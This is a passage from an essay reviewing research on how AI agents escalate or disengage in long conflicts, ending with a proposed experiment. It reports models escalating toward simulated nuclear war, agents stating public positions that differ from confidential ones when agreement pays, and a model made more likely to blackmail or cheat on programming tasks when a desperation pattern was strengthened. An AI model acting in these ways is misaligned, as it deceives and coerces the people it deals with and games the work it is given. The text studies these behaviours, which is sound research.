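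GPT-5.2's play in the nuclear crises fits the same pattern. On Payne's scale, where nuclear signalling is 125 and full nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It reached 1,000 twice, both times only because simulated accidents made its chosen action more severe. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, developers who want a turn limit to reduce escalation should probably not tell agents when it will take effect.

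Forgetting can also slow escalation if an old insult influences an agent less as the context fills. But it can prolong a conflict if the agent forgets its partner's earlier cooperation.

Developers can design a harness that keeps reminding a model of past betrayals. Payne's harness showed each model its opponent's last five turns and a separate list of serious betrayals. The strength assigned to each betrayal fell by about 15 per cent per turn, so about half remained after four turns and a fifth after ten. The harness had no matching list of times when the opponent had shown unusual restraint. People may remember conflicts in a similarly lopsided way, but here the imbalance was a design choice that a developer could reverse.

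Agents can also leave a dispute or make peace without fatigue or a limit that forces them to stop. In the earlier experiments, they sometimes walked away, left hostile comments unanswered, agreed to a truce or returned to cooperation after a betrayal.

But an agent needs a way to leave an exchange. In another test, a researcher confronted Ash, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for naming him in a public post without his consent. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and kept demanding more. Ash eventually deleted several people's details from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered whenever someone addressed it again. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to mute anyone.

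Ash acted much as an ashamed person might, but its apologies did not appease the researcher, who was deliberately testing how far it would go. Ash did refuse to delete its whole memory file. The confrontation ended only when Ash's owner told it that it could stay and could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Calling a human can therefore end such an exchange if the human has authority over the agent and arrives in time.

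In the chats that Zeng and colleagues examined, apologies did not reliably calm people either. Users were hostile after 3.16 per cent of the models' apologies, compared with 1.66 per cent of other replies. The link weakened but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for whether the user had already been hostile.

Apologising does not necessarily provoke people. A model often apologises after failing at something, and the failure itself can annoy the user. More than half of the genuine apologies the researchers checked deflected the request without fixing anything. Models that apologised more often also received less hostility overall. An apology with a repair, such as restoring a deleted file, may work much better, but the study did not test this.

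### Whether an audience restrains agents

Agents that respond to an audience might show something like embarrassment without feeling it. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* tests this by asking for two responses in each turn of a debate, one that the other participant sees and one that it supposedly never sees. The ten models took part in workplace, political and academic debates in which neither agent was told to agree or to win.

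The researchers changed the social stakes for one of the two agents. In some debates, a shared history or a future benefit gave that agent something to gain by agreeing with its partner. In others, the added background supported the agent's original position.

| Background given to the agent | Public and confidential positions differed |
|---|---|
| Supports its original position | 0.5% |
| None added | 2.8% |
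| Makes agreement advantageous | 39.9% |

Visibility alone seems to have little effect. Agents changed what they said in public mainly when disagreement had negative social consequences. Models also differed greatly. When a shared history favoured agreement, the two positions differed in 9.3 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a confidential response about a promotion, one agent said it had publicly supported the candidate to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence insufficient. The researchers do not treat the confidential answers as a model's true beliefs. An agent may simply write what usually follows a promise of confidentiality in human text, which is often a more candid opinion.

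These debates measured agreement, not hostility, but they suggest that an audience could restrain an agent that would lose something by being rude. An audience could also encourage aggression. In Payne's alliance scenario, allies were watching for signs of weakness, and several models cited their credibility as a reason to escalate. Goffman's account of face allows for both effects. The effect depends on whether the audience seems more likely to punish aggression or to punish retreat.

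### Emotion-like states inside models

Agents might also have internal states that influence a conflict in some of the ways emotions do. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), in which traumatic stories raised a measure of "anxiety" in language models, and prompts about meditation or breathing lowered it. This shows that earlier text can change how a model responds to later questions, but not whether it makes the model more or less hostile.

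Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) provides more direct evidence because the researchers changed activity inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found patterns of activity that corresponded to concepts such as desperation and calm. In tests, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task, while strengthening the calm pattern made this less likely. The patterns therefore affected the model's conduct as well as its descriptions of emotion. These experiments do not show whether the model feels anything.

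The patterns mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the text the model was processing or about to write, not a lasting mood. They are therefore a poor match for fatigue, which builds up in people even when the subject changes. But a quarrel that stays in the context could activate the same pattern in every turn. If so, removing the quarrel from the context might calm the agent at once, whereas a person would still be tired or angry.

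An agent without human feelings may still have something that restrains it in an argument. A pattern that works like calm could reduce hostility, and one that works like desperation could increase it. Researchers could measure both patterns during a long argument and check whether they change before the agent becomes harsher or leaves.

### A test of the fatigue hypothesis

None of these studies compares long arguments between agents with equivalent arguments between people. To do so, researchers could give pairs of people and pairs of agents the same dispute, such as who was to blame for a failed joint project. Both groups would use the same text interface and the same set of opening messages, which would range in hostility. The instructions would not mention winning or staying in the conversation. For up to 200 turns, each side could reply, propose a settlement or leave without penalty.

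Researchers would need to measure the hostility of each turn separately from the chance that someone leaves. Suppose half the pairs have a steady hostility rating of 2 and the other half a steady rating of 4. The average starts at 3 but rises to 4 if all the milder pairs leave, even though no pair has escalated. Following the same pairs over time, as Zeng and colleagues did, avoids mistaking these departures for escalation, but researchers would also need to record when the other pairs left.

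To study the effect of history, researchers could pause an argument between agents after 10, 50 and 100 turns and continue it in three versions. In each version, one agent would receive the same latest insult, preceded by the full history, no history, or neutral text of the same length as the history. The neutral text would show whether context length alone changes the reply.

Because a person's memory of an argument cannot be erased, a new volunteer could replace one of the participants, with or without reading the transcript. A volunteer who read it would know what it reveals about the quarrel but would not be tired from taking part.

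| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People become more likely to leave as the argument goes on, but agents do not | People have a brake that agents lack |
| New volunteers who read the transcript stay longer than the original participants would have | Tiredness makes people leave, beyond what they know about the quarrel |
| Agents reply more harshly with the full history than with neutral text | The quarrel itself makes agents harsher |
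| Agents keep arguing at a steady or falling level of hostility | Missing brakes make exchanges longer but not harsher |

Some pairs should argue in front of an audience and others in private. Each participant could also write a confidential response every turn, although the researchers would need a group that skips this step in case it changes the argument. Another version could charge the sender part of a bonus for each message, to test whether a price can replace fatigue in ending an exchange. Agents may not value points the way people value money, so the clearest comparison would be between agents with and without the charge.

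The experiment would not need a very large sample. If a participant has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in a given turn, about 750 independent turns would estimate that chance to within one percentage point. A hundred pairs could provide that many in eight turns each. Turns within one argument are not fully independent, so the researchers would need more than this, especially late in the experiment, when many people may already have left.
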